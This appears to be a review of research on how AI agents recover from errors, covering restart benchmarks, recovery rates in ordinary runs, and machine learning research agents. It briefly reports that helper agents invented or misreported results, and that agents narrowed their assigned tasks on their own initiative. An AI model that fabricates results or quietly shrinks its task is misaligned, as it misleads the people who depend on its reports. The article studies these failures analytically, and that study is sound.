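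Hu and colleagues measured error awareness, partial completion and full completion. Error awareness is the share of cases in which the agent recognised a problem with the earlier work in its first three passages of reasoning after the restart. Partial completion is the weighted share of the task's requirements that the agent met. Full completion is pass@3, the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts met every requirement. The table shows each agent's lowest and highest scores across the six restart points, along with its pass@3 from a clean start on the shorter tasks that the researchers used to build the test.

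| Agent | Error awareness | Partial completion | Full completion (pass@3) | Pass@3 from a clean start on the shorter tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.5 | 16–32% | 55–69% | 19–26% | 85% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 19–44% | 24–48% | 0–8% | 69% |
| Kimi-K3 | 8–19% | 33–42% | 7–23% | 67% |
| EvoCUA-32B | 22–33% | 16–27% | 2–6% | 18% |
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 14–26% | 2–8% | 0–1% | 9% |
| OpenCUA-72B | 14–26% | 3–6% | 0–1% | 5% |

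The agents rarely noticed the error at first and rarely completed the whole task. How well an agent performed from a clean start did not predict how often it noticed errors. Kimi-K3 completed 67% of the shorter tasks but recognised at most 19% of its errors, while OpenCUA-72B completed 5% and recognised up to 26%.

However, these scores do not estimate how often agents repair their errors in general. The collection contains only errors that the same agent had already failed to repair, because it leaves out every successful run and every mistake that an agent undid itself. The selection also puts better agents at a greater disadvantage, because they fail only on the tasks they find hardest. Only 69 of the 2,250 starting points came from GPT 5.5, compared with 683 from OpenCUA-72B.

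Runs in which the agent noticed the error succeeded only slightly more often than the others, at 15.6% compared with 12.2% when averaged across the agents. Some agents may have noticed the error after the first three passages of reasoning, or repaired it without comment, and either would narrow the measured gap. Errors that are easy to notice may also be easier to repair, which would widen it. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much noticing helps, but it fits the finding in SecondChance that a warning alone achieves little.

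*Recovering Policy-Induced Errors* (Bu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found a similarly weak link between recognising an error and completing the task on shorter computer tasks. When agents took over immediately after the mistake, one built on GPT 5.1 completed 56% of tasks and Qwen3-VL-Plus completed 55%, although the first recognised the error in 35% of cases overall and the second in 65%. These completion rates are far higher than those in CUA-Recovery, probably in part because the tasks are shorter. They fell to 29% and 34% when the agents took over five steps later.

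CUA-Recovery shows no such steady decline. Hu and colleagues report that GPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 were more aware of the error when restarted 25 steps after it rather than 20, but completed fewer tasks. They suggest that the error's effects were easier to see by then, but the screenshot showing its cause was no longer in the agent's record, which holds only the latest 20 screenshots. This is plausible, but the evidence is weak. The cases differ between the two restart points because the researchers left out those in which the error had already become obvious. Claude Opus 4.8 also had so few cases that its 7.7% completion rate at 20 steps, which fell to zero at 25, probably represents one success out of thirteen.

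The full-completion scores also depend on a strict grader. On a sample of 80 tasks, human judges passed 20, while the language model that graded the test passed 15 of those and no others. If it was equally strict on the remaining tasks, human judges would have given the best agent about 34% instead of 25.5%. The awareness comparison used a program that checked the final data, and it seems to have been more lenient. It passed more than 30% of one agent's single attempts, while the language model gave no agent more than 25.5%, even with three attempts. Judging by the partial-completion scores, GPT 5.5 usually got more than half of the work right.

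### Returning to the state before the mistake

In *Lost in Recovery*, Bang, Park and colleagues (2026) separately tested one way to recover, which is going back to an earlier state. They took successful runs on ordinary desktop tasks, stopped each partway through, and had the same language model deliberately take a wrong step. The agent then had to restore the computer to its previous state. An attempt counted as successful only if the screen almost exactly matched the earlier screenshot and replaying the rest of the original actions from that point still completed the task.

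Agents rarely restored the earlier state without instructions. Claude Sonnet 4.6 did so in 27% of cases when allowed up to two steps, but in only 6% when allowed up to ten. GPT-5.4's rate fell from 18% to 5%. Explicit instructions to go back raised success by about 18 percentage points on average. Bang and colleagues conclude that agents have a latent ability to recover but rarely use it unprompted.

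The instructions came with a picture of the state to restore, so they resemble a repair plan more than a notice. This result is therefore consistent with SecondChance, where a notice barely helped. In both experiments, agents did much better when they knew what a correct repair would look like.

Unprompted agents probably succeed less often with more steps because of the scoring rule. If an agent undoes its mistake in two steps and then continues the task, its screen no longer matches the earlier screenshot after ten steps. The test counts this as a failure, although it is what a user would want. The low scores therefore show that unprompted agents do not stop at the earlier state, but they are much weaker evidence of whether the agents repair the error.

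Bang and colleagues also tested whether returning an agent to just before its mistake works better than starting the task again. They took 83 tasks that EvoCUA-32B had failed, used a language model to find the first mistake in each, and replayed the agent's actions to restore the computer to the point just before it. With one or two further attempts, the agent solved more tasks from that point than from the beginning. The advantage shrank as the number of attempts rose to five.

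When agents had to restore the earlier state themselves, the benefit was small and uncertain. Qwen3.5-9B's success rate on whole tasks rose from 39% to 40–44%, depending on what information it received. EvoCUA-32B's fell from 55% to 52%, perhaps because it was very poor at restoring earlier states and often made things worse. Both changes are about as large as the differences between repeated runs of the same system.

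### From office errors to research errors

Most of the models in SecondChance are much weaker than today's best, and the settings probably lowered some of their scores. Dokme and colleagues switched off extended reasoning in several models and set it to low in others, including GPT-6.1-sol. In the running-total experiment, models that reasoned before answering were far less affected by the errors in their record, so more reasoning might have raised scores in SecondChance too.

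The agents also had to treat another model's actions as their own. This could make an error easier to see, since Chen and colleagues found that a model rejects a false claim more readily when it appears outside its own reasoning. It could also make the error harder to repair, because the agent does not know why the other model acted as it did. Comparing SecondChance with CUA-Recovery does not settle the question, because the two differ in many other ways.

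Dokme and colleagues balanced the different kinds of error instead of matching how often each occurs, and they counted only actions that left something wrong in the data. This excluded commands that fail without changing anything, which may be the easiest errors for agents to handle. The 16% therefore does not estimate the share of all errors that GPT-6.1-sol repairs.

All of these tests involve office work, customer service or everyday apps, and recovering from errors in research could be easier or harder. An agent that has split the mole photographs wrongly can usually correct its code and run it again, without a customer's permission or a special tool for undoing the change. But it can't look up the true accuracy of a new classifier the way a customer-service agent can often look up the right phone line in the company's records. A restart experiment for research would need saved projects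 that contain natural mistakes, and a grader that can tell a repaired result from one that only looks plausible.

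## Recovery rates counted in ordinary agent runs

In a restart experiment, the researchers choose which errors an agent faces. Other researchers measure how often agents repair the errors they make in normal work by reading complete runs, marking each error and checking whether the agent later fixed it. These counts can include the failed commands that SecondChance left out. The recovery rates range from below 20% to almost 90%, largely because the studies count different things.

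### Repairs in desktop and web tasks

Duan and colleagues built ReInBench, a data set of 1,259 runs containing 1,403 errors. Agents used desktop programs and a browser in 986 runs, and only websites in the other 273. Two language models marked the errors independently, and three researchers checked every label. For each error, the annotators stated what would show that it was gone, such as the departure city appearing in the right field.

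Agents repaired 659 of the 1,202 errors in desktop tasks (54.8%) and 66 of the 201 in web tasks (32.8%). The median repair took two steps on the desktop and three on the web, but the slowest took 78 and 48. The lower web rate doesn't show that errors on websites are harder to repair, because a different agent did the web tasks and its records contained no screenshots, so the annotators may have missed some repairs.

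An error counted as repaired once it no longer blocked the task, whether or not the agent finished. In 172 of the 725 repairs, the agent never visibly recognised the error. A recovery rate calculated as the catch rate times the repair rate would leave out these 172 repairs.

Agents completed 60% of the tasks in which they repaired every error, 18% of those in which they repaired some, and 21% of those in which they repaired none. Easy tasks probably make both repair and completion more likely, so repair can't explain the whole difference. Partial repair was no better than none, as expected if one remaining error is usually enough to make a task fail. The completion of 21% of tasks without any repairs suggests that some errors do no harm.

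Duan and colleagues also suggest that agents learn from their repairs. After an agent had repaired one error, it repaired 76% of later errors of the same type in that run, compared with 47.5% of errors of other types. But an agent that has repaired one error has already shown it can handle that type, so it might have repaired the later ones just as often without the earlier experience.

### Better models and fewer errors

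Newer models may repair a larger share of their errors. In ReInBench's desktop tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 repaired 65.9%, compared with 45.6% for the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The gap was about the same on tasks where every model made errors, so an easier mix of tasks does not explain it.

An agent with a lower recovery rate can still finish with fewer unrepaired errors. Kimi K2.5 repaired 60.9% of its desktop errors, a smaller share than Sonnet 4.5, but it made fewer errors. It left 0.31 errors unrepaired per run, compared with 0.35 for Sonnet 4.5.

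In *LH-Bench* (2026), three coding agents turned designs made in Figma, a program for designing screens, into code. A language model identified 590 errors in the 96 runs, and the agents repaired 70% of them. OpenAI's Codex repaired the largest share (74%) but also made the most errors, and it deployed the result in only 21 of its 34 runs. Google's Gemini CLI repaired the smallest share (64%) but deployed the result in all 30 of its runs.

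### Counting errors, steps or runs

*ReflectPO* (Li and Cai, 2026), which proposes a way to train agents to recover, reports much lower rates from a preliminary study. Li and Cai tested Qwen3-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters, on tasks from BFCL and τ²-bench, two of the benchmarks behind SecondChance. They used another language model, GPT-5.6 Terra, to judge the runs three times and averaged the results. Qwen3-8B made errors in 84% of its runs. It repaired 18.7% of its erroneous steps and repaired every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any.

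Qwen3-8B is a small model, which probably explains part of the difference from ReInBench. The counting method also matters, because Duan and colleagues treat a mistake and the failed attempts to fix it as one error, while Li and Cai count every wrong step. An agent that repeats a mistake ten times and never fixes it therefore adds one unrepaired error to ReInBench and ten to Li and Cai's total. Li and Cai's judge also ignored failures that a tool caused and reasonable attempts that didn't work. Agents can often recover from these easily, so including them might have raised their recovery rate.

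Li and Cai's results on two benchmarks show that the share of wrong steps a model repairs only weakly predicts the share of runs in which it repairs every error. Qwen3-8B repaired 19.2% of its wrong steps on BFCL and 17.5% on τ²-bench. Among runs with at least one error, it repaired every error in 18% on BFCL but only 3.4% on τ²-bench. Wrong steps were more common on τ²-bench (29% of all steps, compared with 16%), so a typical run probably needed more repairs. Many of the unrepaired errors on τ²-bench can't have been fatal, because the model passed about a third of the tasks even though only about 7% of its runs had no unrepaired errors.

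Suppose an agent carries out the mole study ten times. Each run crashes four times, perhaps because of a missing file or a misspelled command, and the agent repairs every crash. In each run, it also splits the data by photograph instead of by patient. It notices this immediately in two runs and corrects it. In the other eight, it trains, evaluates, analyses and reports with the bad split, which adds four more wrong steps to each run. The same ten runs then yield all of these rates:

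| What the researcher counts | Repaired | Recovery rate |
|---|---|---|
| Crashes | 40 of 40 | 100% |
| All errors, counting each bad split once | 42 of 50 | 84% |
| All wrong steps | 42 of 82 | 51% |
| Silent errors | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| Runs in which the agent repaired every error | 2 of 10 | 20% |
| The same, among failed runs only | 0 of 8 | 0% |

The agent repairs 84% of its errors, but the hospital receives only two sound reports out of ten.

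### Errors with and without a clear signal

Even within one set of runs, the type of feedback can greatly change the recovery rate. In *LH-Bench*, agents repaired more than 85% of errors that came with structured messages, such as compiler errors, which typically identify the faulty line. They repaired only 17% of errors that appeared as ambiguous signs of a configuration problem.

Agents do not always recover from a mistake after seeing an error message. *StateMirror* (2026) examined 1,931 runs in which a coding agent had invented something that did not exist, such as a file path or software module. When agents recovered, they took a median of three steps. In 30% of cases, the agent never retried the command, continued for a median of 18 more steps, and failed the task. The study counts a recovery only if the agent later runs the intended command successfully, while Duan and colleagues also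 accept a valid alternative route.

Feedback can also help an agent recover from a mistake it doesn't recognise. In *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable*, human annotators marked the first mistake in runs from several benchmarks. Agents still solved the task in 30.5% of cases, which the paper counts as recoveries. In software engineering, agents overlooked 76% of their first mistakes but still solved 72% of the tasks. In terminal tasks, they usually noticed the mistake but solved only 19% of the tasks.

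The paper attributes this contrast to feedback, since tests can expose errors that the agent's reasoning missed and confirm that repairs worked. This is plausible, but the tasks and models also differed, and the paper calls the comparison directional because of its smaller samples.

The 30.5% recovery rate also leaves out runs that went wrong gradually. About 43% of failed runs had no single mistake that the annotators could identify as the turning point. If these runs counted as failures to recover, the rate would be about 20%.

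### Recovery in larger tasks

The highest rates come from simulated business work in which the software reports a failure. In *SkillHorizon*, Liu, Su and colleagues (2026) tested five language models on 1,050 tasks such as reconciling payments and rerouting passengers. The tasks ranged from 64,000 to a million tokens (words or word fragments), measured by the text in the tool calls and results of a successful reference run. When an agent's work on a goal failed a check, a program recorded whether the same goal passed a later check. The count covers 35,265 failed goals in 3,471 runs.

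Agents repaired 84.4% of failed goals within three further checks on the smallest tasks and 69.6% on the largest. These figures average the rates of individual runs, so a run with fifty failures counts the same as a run with one. Allowing seven checks raised the rates to 87.9% and 73.0%, leaving the gap almost unchanged. All five models did worse on the largest tasks. The program counted only errors that the environment had reported to the agent, so these rates don't measure recovery from silent errors.

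The decline came mostly from repairs that did not work. The share of failed goals that agents rechecked later in the run but never got to pass rose from 5.8% to 15.8%, while the share they never rechecked rose from 5.4% to 10.1%. Length may not be the only cause, because the larger tasks also had more connections between their parts, and the mix of business settings among the failures varied with task size.

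Larger tasks also required many more repairs. Runs with at least one failed goal averaged three failed goals on the smallest tasks and twenty on the largest. On the largest tasks, agents eventually repaired about 74% of failed goals, and about 27% of the runs that had failed a check went on to succeed. If each repair were independent and had a 74% chance of success, an agent would complete all twenty only about 0.2% of the time. The failures must therefore cluster, with some runs having only a few that the agent repairs and others accumulating many that it doesn't. Raising an average recovery rate to the power of the average number of errors can greatly underestimate the chance of success.

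### Language models as annotators

A recovery rate can be wrong because the annotator missed some errors or counted correct work as errors. Suppose an agent repairs 50 of 100 errors, and the annotator overlooks half of the unrepaired ones because they left no trace. The measured rate is then 50 out of 75, or 67%. Counting correct work as errors lowers the measured rate, since the agent will rarely do anything that looks like a repair.

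Language models both miss failures and flag runs that succeeded. *Locating Hidden Failures Makes Long-Horizon Agents More Reliable* asked several models which software-engineering runs had failed. Claude Opus 4.6 identified only 32% of the failed runs. GPT-5.5 identified 82%, but about two in five of the runs it flagged had not failed. The rates from *LH-Bench* and Li and Cai depend on language models' judgements, so they could be too high or too low. Human checks make ReInBench's labels more reliable, although the reviewers could see the models' labels and explanations, which may have influenced them.

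### Runs selected by their outcome

Failed runs can show how recovery fails, but not how often agents recover. In most of the 95 failed multi-agent runs that Wang and colleagues studied, the agents had evidence of the error but did not act on it.

The agents never mentioned the evidence in 41 of these runs, and in 19 an agent acknowledged it but carried on anyway. An agent or tool flagged a problem in 29 of the 95 runs, but no response fully removed the error. The agents typically changed their next action but kept the false belief behind it, so the same problem returned in another form.

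The sample probably excludes runs in which the agents repaired every fatal error, so this result does not mean that these systems have a recovery rate of zero. Even the failed runs contain successful repairs. People had already labelled the decisive mistake in 88 of them, and in 11 of these the study's annotator, the language model Claude, placed the origin of the failure later. Wang and colleagues checked the 11 cases and found that most of the labelled mistakes were real errors that the agents had repaired before a different error made the run fail.

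*Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) studied 1,794 successful and failed attempts at terminal tasks by seven language models, each with three harnesses. Claude Opus 4.6 drafted the labels, and two people reviewed them and made the final decisions. Agents recovered from at least one error in 71% of the 610 successful runs. Each of the 1,184 failed runs contained a decisive error from which the agent did not recover.

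Agents recovered in about 433 of 1,617 runs with errors, or 27%. This count includes both successful and failed runs, because reading only one group would suggest that agents always recover or that they never do.

Sorting runs by outcome can also distort comparisons between them. Zhao and colleagues found that agents responded to at least one sign of an error in 92% of successful runs but only 37% of failed ones, and suggest that acting on such signs makes recovery possible. But in failed runs they counted only responses before the point from which the agent never recovered, typically around step 12, while in successful runs the agent had the whole run to respond. Comparing equally long stretches would show how much of the gap reflects a difference in behaviour.

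## Records of machine learning research agents: crashes and disappointing results

Research agents spend much of their time on experiments that fail. When a program crashes, the agent has an error message to work from, but when it runs and scores badly, the agent has to judge whether the idea is poor, the code contains a silent error, or the experiment was too small to show anything. Records suggest that machine learning agents now repair most crashes but handle disappointing results much less well.

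### How AIDE builds recovery into its search

Jiang, Schmidt and colleagues (2025), in *AIDE*, describe an agent that several later systems copy or extend. AIDE (AI-Driven Exploration) writes many versions of a program and stores them in a tree, where each new version branches off the one it modifies. A language model carries out three operations:

- **Draft:** write a new program from scratch.
- **Debug:** read the error log of a crashed program and fix the fault while keeping the overall approach.
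- **Improve:** make one change to a working program, so that the effect on its score is measurable.

AIDE chooses its next operation by a fixed rule. It first drafts a set number of programs. It then debugs a crashed program, unless that branch has reached the debug depth, which is a limit on successive repairs. If there is nothing left to debug, it improves the working program with the best score. When the budget runs out, it returns the program with the highest validation score.

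A crash rarely makes a run fail, because it leaves the other branches intact and AIDE needs only one working program at the end. But the search doesn't check for silent errors, and because AIDE chooses programs by validation score, it favours any error that raises the score. In the mole study, for example, AIDE would prefer a program that wrongly split the data by photograph.

The debug limit can make the agent drop a good idea, but without a limit, a bug that the agent can't fix could use up the whole budget. Suppose the agent has a 20% chance of fixing a certain bug at each attempt, and the limit is five attempts. It will then drop the idea about a third of the time, however good the idea is.

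### A shared record of known bugs

In *Recovering Wasted Compute in Autoresearch Agents*, Au, Acherjee and colleagues (2026) measured how well AIDE recovers from crashes. They tested it on nine prediction tasks from competitions on the website Kaggle, all using data in tables. AIDE used the language model GPT-5-mini and attempted each task ten times, with two hours and 22 processor cores per run. A run earned a gold medal if its score would have placed it in the top 10% of human competitors.

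Ordinary AIDE wasted much of its time on bugs it had already encountered. It receives the error message from a crash only when writing the program to repair that crash, so it makes the same mistake again in other branches. In one run on a rainfall task, the agent used an outdated option of LightGBM, a popular machine learning library, and 72 of its 74 programs failed.

Au and colleagues added a record of bugs that all branches share. It works in three steps:

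1. When a program crashes, the system reduces the error message to the type of error, a short description and the approach that caused it.
2. It adds this entry to the shared record. If another program later gets past the error, the system also records what worked.
3. Before the language model drafts or improves a program, it receives a list of code to avoid and known replacements. Before it debugs one, it receives the repairs that have failed or succeeded for that particular error.

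The system also abandons a branch as soon as a program runs out of time or leaves an empty log.

The table compares 90 runs with the record and 90 without it. A bug streak is a series of consecutive crashed programs, and the agent escapes it when a working program follows.

| | Ordinary AIDE | AIDE with the shared record |
|---|---|---|
| Programs that repeated a bug from the same run | 46.0% | 7.8% |
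| Programs that ran without error | 54.7% | 79.0% |
| Bug streaks escaped | 86.2% | 96.8% |
| Bug streaks escaped at the first attempt | 41.4% | 72.4% |
| Average attempts to escape | 6.43 | 1.40 |
| Runs with a valid submission | 73 of 90 | 90 of 90 |
| Gold medals | 22 | 38 |

The record helped by shortening long streaks of failed attempts. If ordinary AIDE had a 41% chance of escaping at every attempt, it would need 2.4 attempts on average. It needed 6.43 because streaks that continued past the first attempt took roughly ten more. Some bugs were probably harder than others, but the agent also kept repeating code that had already failed. With the record, Au and colleagues measured an average of 1.4 attempts, which matches a constant 72% chance, so the attempts behaved much like the independent ones in the retry formula.

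These figures need some care because an agent can escape a bug streak without fixing the bug. In the rainfall run, the best program worked because it left out early stopping, which ends training once the validation score stops improving. The reason given in a code comment was "environment limitations".

The agent also can't have learned everything in the record from its own crashes. At the first step, 69% of runs with the record had a working program, compared with 3% of ordinary runs. A record that started empty could not have helped at that point, so the system probably had some information about the installed software from the beginning. The comparison may overstate how much an agent learns from its mistakes within a single run.

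The system in *Agent Stack for ML Training Lifecycle* (2026) saves successful repairs for future runs, which is useful in itself. When the fault is in the harness, the agent proposes a change to it, which goes through the usual code review and tests.

A record must also include the reason for a failure. Au and colleagues tried to make another agent, ML-Master, spend more effort tuning its models' settings. The agent adopted tuning code that crashed. Its memory marked the code as faulty but did not record why, and the agent kept trying variations of the same approach.

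### Working code and good results

An agent can recover from every crash and still produce a mediocre model. Jiang and colleagues cite OpenAI's tests of the agent AIDE on MLE-bench, a set of 75 Kaggle competitions. Using the language model o1-preview, AIDE made a valid submission in 83% of attempts but won a medal in only 17%.

Working code gives an agent more chances to improve. In the rainfall run with the shared record, 31 of 39 programs worked. The agent used them to develop a combination of three models that scored 0.95, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The run without the record scored 0.87 with a single model.

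Across all 163 AIDE runs that produced a submission, however, the correlation between the number of working programs and the final score was only 0.22, so differences in the amount of working code account for about 5% of the variation in scores. On the Kaggle task S5E8, the record raised the share of working programs from 9% to 59%, but the average score fell slightly, from 0.969 to 0.967. On S5E12, the share rose from 14% to 64%, and the average score fell from 0.727 to 0.725.

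One poor run accounts for the fall on S5E8. The averages for ordinary AIDE also leave out seven runs on these two tasks that produced no submission. Someone who needed a model would still be better off with the record, but mainly because every run that used it produced a model.

The extra gold medals came mostly from better models, not from runs that would otherwise have failed to produce a valid submission. Ten of the 16 were for the rainfall task, where ordinary AIDE had made a valid submission in nine of ten runs but won no medals. ML-Master's gold medals rose from 18 to 29 with the record, even though all 90 of its ordinary runs had produced a valid submission. Again, one task accounted for most of the gain, rising from no gold medals to ten. A different choice of nine tasks could have given a much smaller or larger improvement.

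GPT-5, a stronger model, shows the same gap between working code and good results. *ML-AutoResearch* (Cai, Saeidi and Behl, 2026) generated 555 machine learning tasks, each with a simple starting solution to improve, and ran GPT-5 up to 256 times on each. GPT-5 produced at least one valid solution on 483 tasks, but on 123 of those it never improved on the starting solution.

### Crash repair in other systems

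Earlier models differed widely in how often their programs crashed. In *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025) asked four models to reproduce 19 improvements people had made to the training speed of GPT-2, an early language model. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had the most crashes, and its crashed programs eventually outnumbered its working ones. DeepSeek-R1 crashed more often than o3-mini when the search included debugging, which suggests it was worse at fixing its own mistakes.

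Gemini 2.5 Pro tended to crash less than the other models, apparently because it did not fully implement the difficult changes, and it reproduced less of the human speed-up than o3-mini did. A low crash count can therefore result from leaving difficult changes incomplete. Searches with no debug operation did about as well as AIDE, which has one, so returning to a working program and trying another change was roughly as effective as repairing a broken one.

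The benchmark also tested whether o3-mini could build on its own results. It achieved about 60% of the first speed-up. When it started from the program it had produced, it achieved about 20% of the second, compared with 60% when it started from the human version. It achieved none of the third. Part of this decline may come from counting the first shortfall again, because the score compares the agent's training time with the human records.

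More recent agents have repaired crashes during long research projects. *Auto Researching, not hyperparameter tuning* (Li, 2026) describes a 27-day campaign in which Claude Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro designed 10,469 experiments on detecting collisions in dashcam videos. When an experiment crashed, the system could send the error message to a language model, apply the model's fix and put the experiment back in the queue. It tried this 64 times, and 52 of the fixes (81%) worked at the first attempt.

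This is about twice ordinary AIDE's first-attempt rate, but the crashes were probably easier to repair because these agents mostly chose settings for an existing program, whereas AIDE writes whole programs. Typical fixes dealt with a missing file or reduced the batch size (the number of examples processed at once) so that the experiment fitted into memory.

A repair can also change what an experiment measures. A smaller batch may affect the score, so the repaired experiment differs from the others in more than the idea under test. The system could repair only experiments that crashed, so silent errors affected about 8,975 experiments before people found them.

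*Auto-RecSys* (2026) describes agents that develop recommendation systems on a company's own servers. In the most autonomous session, an agent made 110 tool calls without human help. It traced failed training jobs to a fault in a shared software library, rebuilt the affected software and resubmitted the experiments. In another case, an agent lost access to its server after finishing its code but before testing it. A second agent, on a different server, noticed that the code was missing and worked out from the log what the first had done. These are selected examples, so they show that such recoveries are possible but not how often they succeed.

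Diagnosis can be the hardest part of a repair. The system in *One Reflection Is Not Enough* (2026) has a language model list several possible causes of a failed experiment and rank them before it chooses a response. The system recovered and obtained measurements on 11 of 12 research topics, compared with 5 of 12 for a version that settled on a single explanation. With only twelve topics, the true improvement could be much smaller. The count also doesn't show whether the measurements supported a useful result.

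### Abandoning a sound method after a crash

An agent can also give up on a method after a crash even though the method would have worked. Zimmer, Pelleriti and colleagues (2026) report in *The Agentic Researcher*, a practical guide based on their own projects, that when a simple bug causes a crash, agents often conclude that the approach "doesn't work" and move on.

In one of their examples, an experiment ran out of memory and the agent concluded that the method "doesn't scale". It then investigated further and found that the code was building a large matrix it did not need. Without the matrix, the method ran and clearly beat the baseline. If the agent in the mole study stopped at a first conclusion like this one, the hospital might receive a report that the new training method is impractical, with no sign that the agent had never properly tested it.

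In their guide, Zimmer and colleagues now instruct their agents to treat a crash as evidence of a bug rather than a bad idea. After a memory error, the agent must find out what is using the memory and try several standard ways to reduce it before it may report that a method does not scale. The agent may use small trial runs to find bugs but not to judge a method. The guide also describes agents that rejected methods because they would take too long to implement, although writing the code typically took less than a minute. It gives no counts, so it doesn't show how common these mistakes are.

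Agents can also make the opposite mistake and keep repairing a program that they should discard. When the code for a new task crashed, Cai and colleagues' system chose at random between repairing it using the error message and rewriting it from scratch. They report that always repairing tends to leave the system stuck with a flawed design, while always restarting throws away useful work. Mixing the two produced more usable tasks, but 359 of 914 tasks (39%) still did not run properly after repeated attempts.

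Au and colleagues tested a different rule for choosing which branch to continue. It favours branches that have produced good programs, while still sometimes trying untested ones. The rule reduced the number of runs with no valid submission from 33 to 15 out of 90. But the runs with and without the rule all began with 20 drafts, whereas ordinary AIDE begins with 5 and had only 17 such runs in the main experiment. The rule may mostly have made up for a problem that the extra drafts created.

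### Changing course when a hypothesis fails

The clearest evidence on disappointing results comes from two case studies in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026). Each used the research question from an unpublished paper, supplied by the researchers who wrote it. One question concerned the personas that language models can adopt. The other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a certain type of prediction model can handle. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 of language-model use and a budget for graphics processors (GPUs) to answer each question and write a paper. The researchers who had supplied the questions then reviewed the results.

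The agents ran hundreds of experiments and fixed every technical problem themselves except one bug in the harness, which the researchers patched. When four rented GPU servers kept crashing, the agent found that a system directory was missing and fixed the problem. Before the study, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question had predicted that the agents would instead get stuck in a loop of errors.

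The research itself was poor, and the original authors gave the papers 2 and 1 out of 6. They thought the agents' first ideas were reasonable and similar to their own. But the agents rejected those ideas after small tests, often on artificial data, and never returned to them. The agent on the detection question considered six approaches and ruled them all out within 14 hours. It spent its remaining time, more than 100 hours, on a paper arguing that no such detector could exist.

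A failed test is weak evidence against an idea if the test would usually miss a real effect. Suppose one idea in five works, and a small test gives a positive result for only 30% of working ideas and for 5% of the others. After a failed test, the chance that the idea works falls only from 20% to about 16%. If six independent ideas all fail their tests, there is still a 64% chance that at least one of them works.

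The agents corrected mistakes within individual experiments. When a repeat of one experiment seemed to overturn the paper's conclusion, the agent checked the statistics and found an error. The main agents, which the researchers had told to double-check the helper agents' work, also caught all five cases in which a helper invented or misreported a result. The agents were much worse at recognising that a whole line of research had failed and starting another.

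An AI reviewer had warned the agents about many of the problems that human reviewers later raised, and it never accepted a draft in some fifteen rounds of revision. The agents responded by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. As in SecondChance, they learned that something was wrong but not how to fix it. The reviewer's verdicts may also have been a poor guide. Both papers deserved rejection, so the study can't show whether the reviewer would have accepted a better one.

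The instructions may also have contributed. The agents had to produce a paper and could not just report that they had failed, so a paper about a negative result was an obvious way to complete the task. Lack of resources is a less likely explanation, since both agents left more than half of their language-model budget unused.

Kirgis and colleagues repeated the detection project with GPT-5.6 Sol and a different harness. This agent found a real data set to test its ideas on, but its experiments were again too small and contributed nothing new. It spent its $3,000 in just over two days, mostly on testing hypotheses, and had little left for developing the best one. The two models managed their budgets in opposite ways, and neither produced a convincing result.

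Two research questions are too few to estimate how often agents fail in this way. The reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers and had already answered the questions themselves. No human researcher worked under the same six-day limit, so the study does not show how much better a person would have done. In an essay about the project, *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, members of the team call the findings tentative and acknowledge that they are known for doubting that AI will soon automate its own development. The team could not test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had restricted its use for frontier AI research.

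A larger study from October, *Into the Unknown* (2026), found similar problems in other sciences. Agents wrote follow-up papers to 15 studies from US national laboratories, based on directions the original scientists had proposed. The papers were unreliable and incomplete. The study attributes this to lenient checking, too little backtracking, and agents narrowing the task on their own initiative. Agents that worked longer did not necessarily write better papers.

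*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) offers a more general explanation, based on 800 annotated runs on 100 research tasks. It identifies 45 patterns of failure and attributes them to the lack of a "metacognitive loop", in which an agent would monitor its own thinking and act on what it found. Classifying failures can't establish that cause by itself. Researchers could test it more directly by adding such a loop to the same agents and checking whether they changed course more often, but the study leaves open whether a better harness alone could make up for what the language models lack.

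## Which research errors can be undone

In machine learning research, an agent can repair an error only if something reveals the error and the agent can restore the state from before it. The table sorts seven common errors by whether they usually meet these two conditions.

| | The agent can usually restore the earlier state | The agent usually cannot |
|---|---|---|
| Something usually reveals the error | Running out of memory; a diverging training run | An overwritten checkpoint or deleted data set with no copy; a spent compute budget |
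| The error is usually silent | Leakage of test data into training | Choosing a model by its test score; publishing a false result |

### Crashes, lost files and spent budgets

A program that runs out of memory stops with an error message and leaves the data and code intact. The agent can reduce the program's memory use and rerun it from the last checkpoint, as long as it has the budget for another run. It loses only the work done since the checkpoint.

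A training run diverges when its loss, the measure of error that training should reduce, climbs instead. The program usually keeps running, so the agent finds out only if it looks at the loss. To recover, it needs a checkpoint from before the climb and usually a lower learning rate, which makes each training step change the model less. If the system saves a checkpoint every 30 minutes and keeps only the latest three, it will have replaced every healthy checkpoint with a faulty one within 90 minutes of the divergence. The agent can then recover only by restarting training from the beginning.

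A command that deletes a data set normally runs without an error message, so the agent may discover the loss only when a later program can't find the file. An overwritten checkpoint is harder to notice because a file with the right name still exists. Restoring either one requires a copy. Without a copy, the agent can replace a lost checkpoint by training again, but it can't recreate the hospital's photographs of moles. If there is no copy, full repair becomes impossible as soon as the command runs. Similarly, in SecondChance, Dokme and colleagues found that wherever they could establish exactly when a repair became impossible, it was at the erroneous action.

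A spent compute budget shows up in the accounts, but the processor hours can't be restored from a backup. Only more money helps, so the agent has to notice the problem while it is still spending. An alert at half the budget would have helped the GPT-5.6 Sol agent in the previous section, which had little budget left to develop its best idea.

### Leakage and overused test sets

Leakage occurs when information from the test set gets into training, as with the bad split in the mole study. To discover it, someone has to read the splitting code or become suspicious of the high score. The agent must then discard every classifier trained on the bad split and redo the work from the split onward. It can do this as long as the photographs still exist and nobody has acted on the report.

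The repair is harder if the leak is in a model that the agent can't retrain. Suppose the classifier builds on a model that a company trained on web images, including the hospital's test photographs. Splitting those photographs again won't remove what the model learned from them. For their experiments in *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) invented a puzzle about sequences of coloured shapes to avoid this problem, since language models have probably been trained on most existing data sets.

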